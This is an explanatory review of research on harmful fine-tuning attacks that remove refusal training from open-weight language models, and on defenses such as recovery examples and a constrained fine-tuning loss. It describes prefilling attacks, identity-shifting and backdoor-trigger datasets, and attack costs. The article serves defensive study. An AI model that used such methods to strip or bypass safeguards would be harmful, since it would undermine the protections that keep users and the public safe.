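# Do deeper or localized safety defenses survive adaptive fine-tuning attacks?

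## Harmful fine-tuning and adaptive attacks

Large language models learn to write by predicting enormous amounts of text, but that stage alone does little to make them refuse dangerous requests. Developers therefore add safety training to teach the model to refuse. But further training, called fine-tuning, can remove those refusals. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters are available to download, run and retrain.

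Researchers have proposed many ways to make refusal harder to remove. Some defenses extend refusal beyond the first few words of an answer, so that a model that has begun to comply can still stop. Others identify the parts of the model responsible for refusal and protect them from change. How well either approach works depends a great deal on what the person fine-tuning the model controls and whether they know about the defense.

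### How a model learns to refuse, and unlearns it

The simplest form of safety training is supervised fine-tuning. A developer collects prompts with target answers and adjusts the model's parameters, its weights, until those answers become likely. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made up of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

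where $p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far, and $|D|$ is the number of training pairs. The formula contains nothing about safety. Safety comes in through the dataset $D$, where the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers.

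Making refusals about 5% of the training pairs is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts, according to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier experiments. The refusals can also be simple. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes a training set that draws its target answers from twenty stock sentences like "I can't comply with that." Commercial developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that human raters prefer.

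Harmful fine-tuning uses the same loss but replaces the refusals with compliant answers. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples for five epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the responses from 1 to 5. With 100 examples, the share of responses with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 80.0% for Llama and from 1.8% to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With ten examples, it rose to 50.0% and 88.8%, respectively. The ten-example run on Llama updated the weights only five times, whereas safety training uses thousands or millions of data points, and Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes relatively surface-level changes.

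Newer models have not fared better. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran a hundred-example attack on six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The models refused more than 90% of harmful test prompts before the attack and at most 6% afterwards. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that further training could bring refusals in OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b close to zero without reducing its capabilities.

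Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models for one epoch on Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions, and the rate of worst-grade responses rose from 0.3% to 16.1% on Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On Llama, the increase was generally larger with smaller batches of examples and with a higher learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations, that the model forgets its earlier training or that learning to be helpful conflicts with learning to be harmless, but their experiments don't distinguish between them.

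Many of these attacks do not touch most of the model's weights at all. They use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced as a cheap way to fine-tune large models. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and learns an addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension $r$, the rank, is small. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) puts the size of this addition at $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ numbers for a matrix with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs. A rank-8 addition to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix therefore has 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than the roughly 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Lee and colleagues used rank 16 for their attack. Having fewer numbers to train puts harmful fine-tuning within reach of people with modest hardware.

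Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model answers harmfully. Qi and colleagues use a strict version that counts only responses given the worst grade. Lee and colleagues mainly report the refusal rate, and they warn against treating it as the complement of ASR. Their refusal classifier and Llama-Guard, a separate safety classifier, disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 responses to harmful prompts. In 92% of these disagreements, the refusal classifier detected no refusal but Llama-Guard rated the response safe. A model can stop giving stock refusals and still give evasive or cautionary answers, so a refusal rate near zero does not necessarily mean an ASR near 100%.

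### Who controls the training

Three situations go under the name of harmful fine-tuning, and they leave the defender with very different powers.

| Setting | Who chooses the data | Who controls the loss and the writable weights | When a defense can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone downloads open weights and attacks them | Attacker | Attacker | Before release only |
| An attacker uses a provider's fine-tuning service | Attacker | Provider | Before, during and after fine-tuning |
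| A customer of such a service has some harmful data by accident | Customer, without intent | Provider | Before, during and after fine-tuning |

Developers who release a model's weights have to build the whole defense into the model before release, because anyone who downloads it can avoid a safer training program by using a different one. Several methods try to do this by simulating an attack during safety training and adjusting the model until the simulated attack has little effect.

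A provider running a service has far more defenses available. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defenses, lists content filters, safety examples mixed into the customer's data, extra loss terms and limits on which layers may change. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate of worst-grade responses fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning. The provider can also repair the model after the customer's training. *Antibody* (2026) notes that this gives the provider more control over what it releases, whereas defenses that act earlier may work only for certain training settings. Since the customer never receives the weights, the provider can also test the resulting model and decline to serve it.

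When contamination is accidental, nobody is adjusting the data to beat the defense, and the harmful share may well be small. A defense that fails against an attacker can still be useful here. Lee and colleagues found this pattern for layer freezing, which preserved most refusals when 5% of the data was harmful but few at 15%. Even so, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds no reliable certificate that a model remains aligned after fine-tuning, which leaves providers without a guarantee to offer. It recommends rerunning a fixed set of safety tests after every update.

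### What makes an attack adaptive

The standard for testing defenses against a deliberate attacker comes from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that the classifier gets wrong because of a change so slight that a person would hardly notice it. Researchers published many defenses against such images in the 2010s, and most were soon broken.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses for image classifiers from that year's ICLR conference. Seven of them obscured the gradient, which attackers use to work out how to change an image to fool the classifier. Standard attacks stalled, even though images that would fool the classifier still existed. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, which left no usable gradient. The designers' own attack reduced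 accuracy only to 50%. Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient from a smooth approximation of the encoding and reduced accuracy to 0% with image changes of the same size. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. The other two defenses, which trained the classifier on attacked images, achieved the accuracy their designers had claimed.

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one "constructed after a defense has been completely specified". The attacker uses everything known about the defense and is limited only by the threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker understands how the defense works. The defender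 may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and hard to extract, like an encryption key. They call resistance to attacks that ignore the defense "necessary but not sufficient".

They hold attackers to the threat model too. An attack outside it may teach something useful but does not break the defense. So a method meant only to protect refusal from a customer's ordinary data has not failed when a determined attacker gets through, unless someone offered it as protection against that attacker.

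*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defenses they examined, using techniques already in the literature, even though almost all of these defenses had been tested against adaptive attacks. Researchers had often reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defense without rethinking it for their own. Passing a test described as adaptive is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the attack targets the component that the particular defense depends on.

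### Why the open-weight attacker has the advantage

Someone attacking an image classifier has to keep the change to the image small. An attacker who holds a model's weights has no such limit and can choose the data, loss, learning rate, training length and which weights to change. The remaining limit is the attack budget, which is the number of examples, training steps and tuning attempts the attacker can use.

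Having to move first makes this worse for the defender. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who commits to a fixed defense before release and an attacker who studies the released weights before choosing a budget. The attacker can read the paper describing the defense, test attacks on a private copy, and keep only the run that worked. The developer doesn't see these attempts and couldn't recall the copies anyway. If the developer trains the defense against a longer simulated attack, the attacker still moves second and can train for even longer. Zloczower and colleagues report that prolonging an attack was enough to erode most of the resistance they measured. Athalye and colleagues had already noted the underlying asymmetry in image classifiers, where an attacker needs to find only one attack that works but a defender has to show that none exists.

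### What a successful defense has to do

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) turned these concerns into four conditions. The paper starts from a measure of harmfulness $f$ and a threshold $\varphi$, the most harm the defender will accept.

Resistance is the central condition and comes in two strengths. Under strong resistance the defended model $M^*$ stays at or below the threshold however many training steps $t$ the attacker takes:

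$$f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \varphi \quad \text{for all } t$$

Weak resistance allows the model to cross the threshold eventually, but the defender tries to delay this until the attack requires more resources than the attacker has.

Experiments can support a claim of weak resistance, up to the largest attack budget tested, but they cannot establish strong resistance because every experiment has a limited budget. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend looking for mathematical guarantees, or for cryptographic locks that prevent unauthorized changes to the weights. The value of weak resistance depends on how much an attack would cost. Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, so a defense that made it a thousand times more expensive would still leave the cost under $200.

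Rosati and colleagues would set the threshold for a successful defense at the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. They accept a looser test as an early research goal, but not as an actual defense. It requires only that the defended model be less harmful after an attack than an undefended model that was successfully attacked. A method can cut the ASR substantially and still miss the stricter threshold.

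Another condition, stability, requires the defended model to perform about as well on harmless tasks as it did before. Generalization requires the defense to work against harmful examples the defender never had, ideally including kinds of harm missing from the defender's data. Trainability requires that harmless fine-tuning still work at roughly the usual speed. Rosati and colleagues treat trainability as optional because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected, but they expect that without it, people with ordinary purposes would have a strong reason to undo the defense. The framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, not attacks that use reinforcement learning or edit the weights directly.

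Stability concerns the model that the developer releases, but capability also matters to the attacker after the attack. Zloczower and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and is still capable, so a defense can work by preventing either result. Some defenses try to keep the model from learning harmful answers. Others let it learn them but make its general ability collapse in the process, which leaves the attacker with a compliant but useless model.

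An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without a capability score, because a low ASR may only reflect a less capable model. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on Alpaca for more epochs, the harmfulness rate did not necessarily keep rising. They suggested that overtraining had probably made the model worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones.

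## Training refusal deeper into the answer

Safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called this shallow alignment and tried to correct it by training a model to switch to a refusal after starting a harmful answer. This almost stopped attacks that tamper with the start of an answer. They also tested the model against fine-tuning attacks from a 2023 study that Qi led. After harmful fine-tuning, it still answered more than half of the harmful test requests.

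### Where safety training takes effect

To see which parts of an answer safety training had changed, Qi and colleagues compared two chat models, one from Meta's Llama-2 family and one from Google's Gemma family, with the base models behind them. They took the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark, paired each with a harmful answer, and fed the answers to both models one token at a time. At each position $t$ they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

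$$D_t=\sum_{v} p_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,h_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,h_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,h_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $h_{<t}$ is the harmful answer so far, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It was large for the first few tokens of the harmful answer and much smaller after them, so from then on the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

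Starting a base model's answers with a refusal phrase is almost enough to make it look safe. The base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the HEx-PHI requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same words reduced the base Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The chat models use such phrases almost every time, and Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

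Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, rather than beginning a harmful answer and breaking off halfway. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because it scores answers that the model produces. A model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes it for continuing one.

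Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, find a further reason in the mathematics of training. Each token in the training data moves the model more strongly the less probable the model finds it. If $z$ is the raw score that the model gives the correct token and $p$ is the resulting probability, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\left(-\log p\right)=p-1$$

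A base model seldom opens with a refusal, so $p$ is small at the first token and the update is close to full strength. After "I cannot", the base model already expects the rest of the refusal, so $p$ is larger and less remains to learn. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model gives each later token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than a constant times $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. This is an idealized case that real text doesn't meet. In their measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token climbed steeply after the first few positions but levelled off around 0.5. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also blame weak training signals late in the answer, but attribute them to the longer chains of context that later tokens depend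 on.

Harmful fine-tuning also has its earliest effect on the first tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples from 2023, in batches of 64, and tracked the loss at each token position. The chat model assigned very low probability to the compliant openings, so the gradients at those positions were large and its predictions there changed most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

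Harmless data can have a similar effect. On Samsum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, the ASR reached 22.1% after ten updates and was only a little higher after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suspect that stock openings are the cause. Chat models learn to begin helpful answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the Samsum summaries start without them. The first updates therefore make large changes to the model's opening tokens, which may also disrupt its refusals.

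These experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, but newer models have the same weakness, some more severely. Bach and colleagues found that the divergence in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 further in. They also tested prefilling, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues it. This attack succeeded 23.0% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 90.1% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 96.1% on Qwen-3-8B. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 prefilled tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in models including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Refusals fell more slowly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but were below 25% after 100 tokens.

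### How a small probability can hide a large one

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of everything after it:

$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\times p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Safety training can make the product tiny by reducing the first factor alone. Suppose that model A begins a certain harmful request with a compliant token only 0.1% of the time, but then goes on to give a harmful answer 90% of the time. Model B begins with a compliant token 1.8% of the time and continues harmfully in only 5% of those cases. (The figures are invented.) The two models have the same overall probability of a harmful answer:

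$$0.001\times0.9=0.018\times0.05=0.0009$$

A tester who only sends harmful requests will see about one failure in 1,100 from either model. If the tester also supplies a compliant first token, model A fails 90% of the time and model B 5%.

The example also suggests why depth might help against fine-tuning. If an attack raised only the first factor, say to 0.8, model A would answer harmfully 72% of the time and model B only 4%. Model B would be that much safer only if the attack didn't also raise its second factor.

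### Recovery examples

To reduce the second factor, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on what they call safety recovery examples. Each starts from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The training program picks a number $k$, places the first $k$ tokens of $h$ after $x$, and trains the model to continue with $r$. The resulting text is incoherent, since an answer may start on the first step of some dangerous instructions and switch mid-sentence to "I cannot fulfill your request". Ordinary training data contain nothing like it, so Qi and colleagues had to construct the examples.

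Half of the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise the program draws $k$ uniformly from 1 to 100, so training covers recovery at many depths. The loss is computed only on the refusal and not on the harmful tokens before it, so the model does not learn to write them.

A recovery example places a refusal deep inside an answer, where the model is unlikely to refuse. Qi and colleagues found this kind of text missing from the training data. The example also produces a strong gradient at a position where ordinary refusals produce a weak one. It should therefore help whether alignment is shallow because of the missing data or because of the weak gradients.

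Training a model only on refusals could make it less useful, so the objective has a second part:

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\substack{(x,h,r)\sim D_H\\k\sim P_k}}\left[-\log p_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\right]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_B}\left[-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\right]$$

The first term trains the model to recover, using the safety dataset $D_H$. The second term trains it on $D_B$, which pairs everyday instructions from Alpaca with answers from the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, so that the model keeps answering ordinary questions as before. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and put 16 safety examples and 64 everyday examples in each batch.

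The safety dataset has only 256 examples. Most of the requests came from an earlier collection of test prompts, and none appear in the benchmarks that Qi and colleagues used for evaluation. The original model wrote the refusals, and a copy that no longer refused after fine-tuning wrote the harmful answers. Ten passes through the dataset take about 160 updates.

The KL divergence from the base model then stayed much higher at later tokens, as intended. Usefulness fell slightly, from a 51.8% to a 49.5% win rate against an older OpenAI model's answers on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues had to add the recovery examples after the original safety training, because Meta has not published its alignment pipeline. They consider this inferior, and training from scratch on such data might produce a more robust model.

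### Tests of the deeper model

Prefilling is the attack most similar to recovery training, and the deeper model resisted it well. With ten harmful tokens prefilled, the ASR fell from 51.5% to 2.9%, and with forty it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model also resisted some attacks absent from its training. When Qi and colleagues varied the sampling settings and kept the worst answer to each request, the ASR on HEx-PHI fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. When they added optimized strings of text to the prompt, it fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

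The fine-tuning tests had less encouraging results. Three of the datasets were harmful. One contained the 100 harmful examples, another, called identity shifting, trained the model to regard itself as completely obedient, and the third, the backdoor dataset, trained it to refuse harmful requests unless they included a secret trigger phrase. The other three datasets covered ordinary tasks: dialogue summaries (Samsum), database queries (SQL Create Context) and school mathematics (GSM8k). Qi and colleagues ran each test with and without warm-up, a gradual increase in the learning rate over the first ten updates. Before fine-tuning, the original model's ASR was at most 1.7% in every test.

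| ASR after fine-tuning on | Original model | Deeper model | Original model, warm-up | Deeper model, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 89.4% | 51.5% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 53.9% | 44.8% | 37.0% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% | 80.5% | 83.6% |
| Backdoor, without trigger | 7.6% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
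| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| GSM8k | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

An ASR of 55.2% is a real improvement on 88.9%, but it is still far above the original model's 1.5% before the attack, the threshold Rosati and colleagues would set for a successful defense. Recovery training helped against the backdoor by about eleven percentage points in one comparison and not at all in the other. Qi and colleagues give no margins of error for the deeper model's fine-tuning runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

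None of these attacks was adaptive. Their designs came from the 2023 study, before recovery examples existed, and nobody adjusted them to the deeper model. The attacks were also short. Each made 25 passes through 100 examples in batches of 64, which is at most 50 updates, less than a third of the number used in recovery training. Qi and colleagues tried only one training length, so we can't tell from their results whether the ASR would have stayed near 55% or kept rising. They say that future adaptive attacks may defeat their methods.

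The deeper model held up much better when the data was harmless. Fine-tuning on Samsum raised its ASR to only 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model, and it learned to summarize dialogues just as well. Warm-up alone provided a good part of this benefit without recovery training, limiting the original model's ASR to 3.8% on Samsum and 3.3% on SQL Create Context. A provider that controls how its customers' fine-tuning is run could therefore use warm-up to prevent most of the accidental damage on these two datasets. Warm-up did not help against the 100 harmful examples, which still raised the original model's ASR to about 89%.

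### Why depth does not protect the weights

Prefilling an answer sets its first tokens but doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still generates every later token using the probabilities that safety training gave it. In the invented example, prefilling sets the first factor to 1 but cannot change the second, so model B stays fairly safe.

Harmful fine-tuning changes both factors because its loss covers every token of the harmful answer, including the later ones that recovery training made improbable. If the attack raises model B's first factor to 0.8 and its second from 0.05 to 0.7, the model answers harmfully 56% of the time, compared with 4% if only the first factor had changed. Recovery training lowers the probability of a harmful continuation in the released model, but it does not limit how much later updates can raise that probability.

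The size of the gradient update depends on $p-1$, so an attacker's data most strongly corrects the tokens that safety training has made least probable. A model with deeper refusal training gives the attacker more positions to change, which may be why its ASR was lower after the same number of updates, but the attacker's loss also produces large updates at those positions. This looks like what Rosati and colleagues call weak resistance.

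Changing the fine-tuning process itself can be more effective. Qi and colleagues also propose a fine-tuning loss that limits changes to the first output tokens, but using it requires the defender to control the training.

### Later work on deeper alignment

Zhang and colleagues independently tested recovery training while developing a rival defense. They prefilled deepened versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B with far more text than the 100 tokens covered in training. With 500 harmful tokens prefilled, the deepened Gemma refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of requests, depending on the benchmark, while the original refused at most 1.3%. The benefit to Gemma extended beyond the depth used in training, though its refusals became less reliable as the prefilled text grew longer.

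Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the deepened Gemma on the harmless Alpaca dataset, using LoRA with rank 32 and a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$. After 50 steps, its refusal rate with 100 prefilled tokens had dropped from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues found a low ASR after harmless fine-tuning, but they tested ordinary harmful requests, which a model can refuse with its first words. Zhang and colleagues started the answer harmfully and checked whether the model could still recover. Together the results suggest that harmless fine-tuning can leave the opening refusal in place while removing the model's ability to recover after a harmful start. The experiments also differ in model, dataset and training method, so a direct comparison would need both tests on the same fine-tuned model.

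Bach and colleagues deepen alignment in another way, by looking at each position for tokens that the base model favors more than the chat model does. They treat these tokens as signs of unfinished safety training and lower their scores on 330 harmful examples. A second loss term keeps the model close to a target that exaggerates how the chat model differs from the base model. The attack success rate under prefilling fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen-3-8B. It fell less on Qwen-2.5-7B, from 85.9% to 44.3%.

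Their fine-tuning test used one epoch of Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset, with LoRA of rank 32 and a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$. Afterwards, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 21.4% on a harmfulness measure (lower is better), compared with 4.4% for a version that had first received the new training. A version trained on recovery examples also scored 4.4%, which supports Qi and colleagues' finding that training refusal deeper into the answer reduces accidental damage. With the new training, the newer models scored about half as high as without it, at 12.3% instead of 25.3% for Llama-3.1 and 13.8% instead of 24.7% for Qwen-2.5. The test did not include attackers who train on harmful answers.

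*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, a method that builds on recovery examples. It starts the answer with 20 to 25 harmful tokens and, during training, removes the refusal direction at random layers and positions so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. DeepRefusal cut the ASR by about 95% across four model families and six attacks, but none of these attacks retrained the model's weights, and the paper explicitly excludes harmful fine-tuning from its scope. The result may still matter for open-weight models, because an attacker can remove a refusal direction without fine-tuning, but it is not evidence that the defense survives further training.

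Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical guarantee instead. They treat text generation as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Some states are refusals, and the aim is to make them absorbing, so that a model that has started to refuse never leaves. Training changes the table of transition probabilities by adding a matrix $B$, which favors staying in a refusal state, with a weight that shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ at each step. For a tolerance $\delta$ and a large enough learning rate, their theorem gives the number of steps after which the probability of leaving is at most $\delta$:

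$$T>\frac{\log\left(\delta(1-\gamma)\right)}{\log\gamma}-1$$

With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this requires 65 steps. The model of training is rough. In the paper's example, the updates would push the probability of staying in refusal above 1 well before the last step, so Kao and colleagues rescale the table. The theorem also assumes that every update favors refusal, which is a more serious limit for open-weight models. Kao and colleagues note that $B$ could equally represent an attacker's preferences, but an attacker's updates would have the opposite sign and the guarantee would no longer apply.

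Lyu and colleagues question whether depth is the right goal. They report that a model can turn to harmful content even after refusing at length, so they train it to recover from harmful passages anywhere in an answer. This improved resistance to the new attack and remained competitive against prefilling and several common prompt attacks. Like recovery training, though, it changes only the weights an attacker would start from.

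Zhang and colleagues' own defense, Any-Depth Alignment, checks the answer while the model is writing it, without changing the model's weights. At regular intervals, the program inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the model's internal activations at that point. A simple classifier uses these to predict whether the answer has become harmful, and if so, the program stops it. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, this check still stopped more than 99% of answers with 100 harmful tokens prefilled. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful answers, it stopped about 90% on Gemma-2 and nearly all on Llama-2.

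Those are strong results for a fine-tuned model, but the harmful training used one-twentieth of the learning rate that Bach and colleagues used on harmless data. The attack was also not adaptive, because it trained the model to comply without trying to mislead the classifier. The method suits a provider that runs the model on its own servers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot guarantee safety once users control the weights, because users can then run the model without the check.

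## Holding the first output tokens in place

Harmful fine-tuning does most of its early damage to the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues designed a loss that a provider can use during fine-tuning to limit changes to those tokens while leaving the rest of the answer free to change. Unlike recovery training, this method leaves the released model as it is and changes only how later fine-tuning works.

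### How the constrained loss works

The ordinary loss keeps pushing up the probability of each token in the training answers until the model is almost certain of it. The constrained loss also keeps track of how far that probability has moved from its value in the original aligned model. For the token $y_t$ at position $t$, the difference is

$$\Delta_t=\log p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

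This is zero at the start, when the two models are identical, and becomes negative as training makes the token more probable. The loss for one answer is

$$L=\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\left(1+e^{\beta_t\Delta_t}\right)$$

where $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at each position. The gradient at position $t$ is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight:

$$w_t=2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t)=\frac{2}{1+\left(p_\theta/p_{\text{aligned}}\right)^{\beta_t}}$$

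Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The weight is 1 before training and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model. When $\beta_t$ is small, the weight shrinks so slowly that the loss behaves like the ordinary one.

Suppose the aligned model gives a compliant opening token a probability of 0.0001, and a few updates on harmful data raise this to 0.01, a ratio of 100. The weight is then about 0.77 if $\beta_t$ is 0.1, 0.18 if it is 0.5, and 0.0002 if it is 2. When $\beta_t$ is 2, the next update has one five-thousandth of its usual strength at that position, so the token's probability stalls near 1%.

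The weight never reaches zero, so the constraint slows the change but doesn't cap it. If training could move each token's score independently, the same hundredfold rise would take about 1.1 times as much training as usual at a $\beta_t$ of 0.1, 2.5 times as much at 0.5 and more than 500 times as much at 2. Real training doesn't meet this condition, because all positions share the same parameters and an update driven by the fortieth token can also change the first.

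Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. They also used a ten-update warm-up.

### Test results and ablations

The main test trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on 100 harmful examples for 25 epochs. With the constrained loss, Llama's ASR was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss and 1.5% before the attack. Gemma's was 1.9%, compared with 81.6% under the ordinary loss and 1.8% before the attack. Gemma's increase is within the margin of error, so on this one attack the defense meets the strict threshold that Rosati and colleagues proposed. Identity shifting was more effective against the constrained loss, with ASRs of 8.1% on Llama and 9.1% on Gemma.

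The next table shows how much the Llama results depend on the settings. The first column uses the ordinary loss without warm-up. The last three columns use the same $\beta$ at every position.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Ordinary loss | Constrained | Constrained, no warm-up | All $\beta$ = 0.1 | All $\beta$ = 0.5 | All $\beta$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 29.1% | 86.2% | 7.2% | 0.5% |
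| ASR, identity shifting | 79.5% | 8.1% | 69.6% | 41.6% | 17.1% | 3.4% |
| ASR, backdoor with trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 9.7% | 74.4% | 24.3% | 1.4% |
| ASR, Samsum | 23.4% | 3.2% | 23.1% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Samsum summary score | 51.7% | 50.1% | 50.2% | 51.7% | 49.8% | 42.5% |
| GSM8k accuracy | 41.7% | 37.4% | 37.2% | 39.4% | 34.8% | 2.1% |

Without warm-up, the ASR rises to 29.1% on the harmful examples and 69.6% on identity shifting. This happens because every position starts with a weight of 1 whatever its $\beta_t$, so the first update is the same as under the ordinary loss, and a few full-strength updates are enough to break Llama's refusals. The constraint can't repair this damage afterwards, because a weight that is always positive can weaken the push toward a harmful token but never reverse it. Warm-up keeps the early updates small while the weights adjust.

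On Samsum, warm-up alone provided nearly all of the safety benefit, and the constrained loss had almost no effect without it. The constraint mattered much more against the 100 harmful examples, where warm-up alone did not help.

The uniform settings test whether the position of the constraint matters. A $\beta$ of 0.1 everywhere gives little protection against the harmful examples. A $\beta$ of 2 everywhere is the safest setting, but it stops the model from learning its new task, and accuracy on GSM8k falls to 2.1%, from 25.5% before fine-tuning. The middle setting of 0.5 is worse than the position-dependent one on all three attacks and on GSM8k. Concentrating the constraint on the first five tokens therefore gives a better compromise between safety and learning the task. Llama's GSM8k accuracy is still about four points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, while Gemma's is no lower.

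Qi and colleagues found no consistent gain from combining the constrained loss with recovery training. With warm-up, the deeper version of Llama had an ASR of 3.0% after identity shifting, compared with 8.1% for the original model. Its ASR was slightly higher than the original model's after fine-tuning on the harmful examples (5.2%) and after the backdoor attack (12.7%).

### What the attacker still controls

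The constrained loss offers no resistance in the open-weight setting, because the constraint is not stored in the released weights and anyone who downloads them can fine-tune with the ordinary loss.

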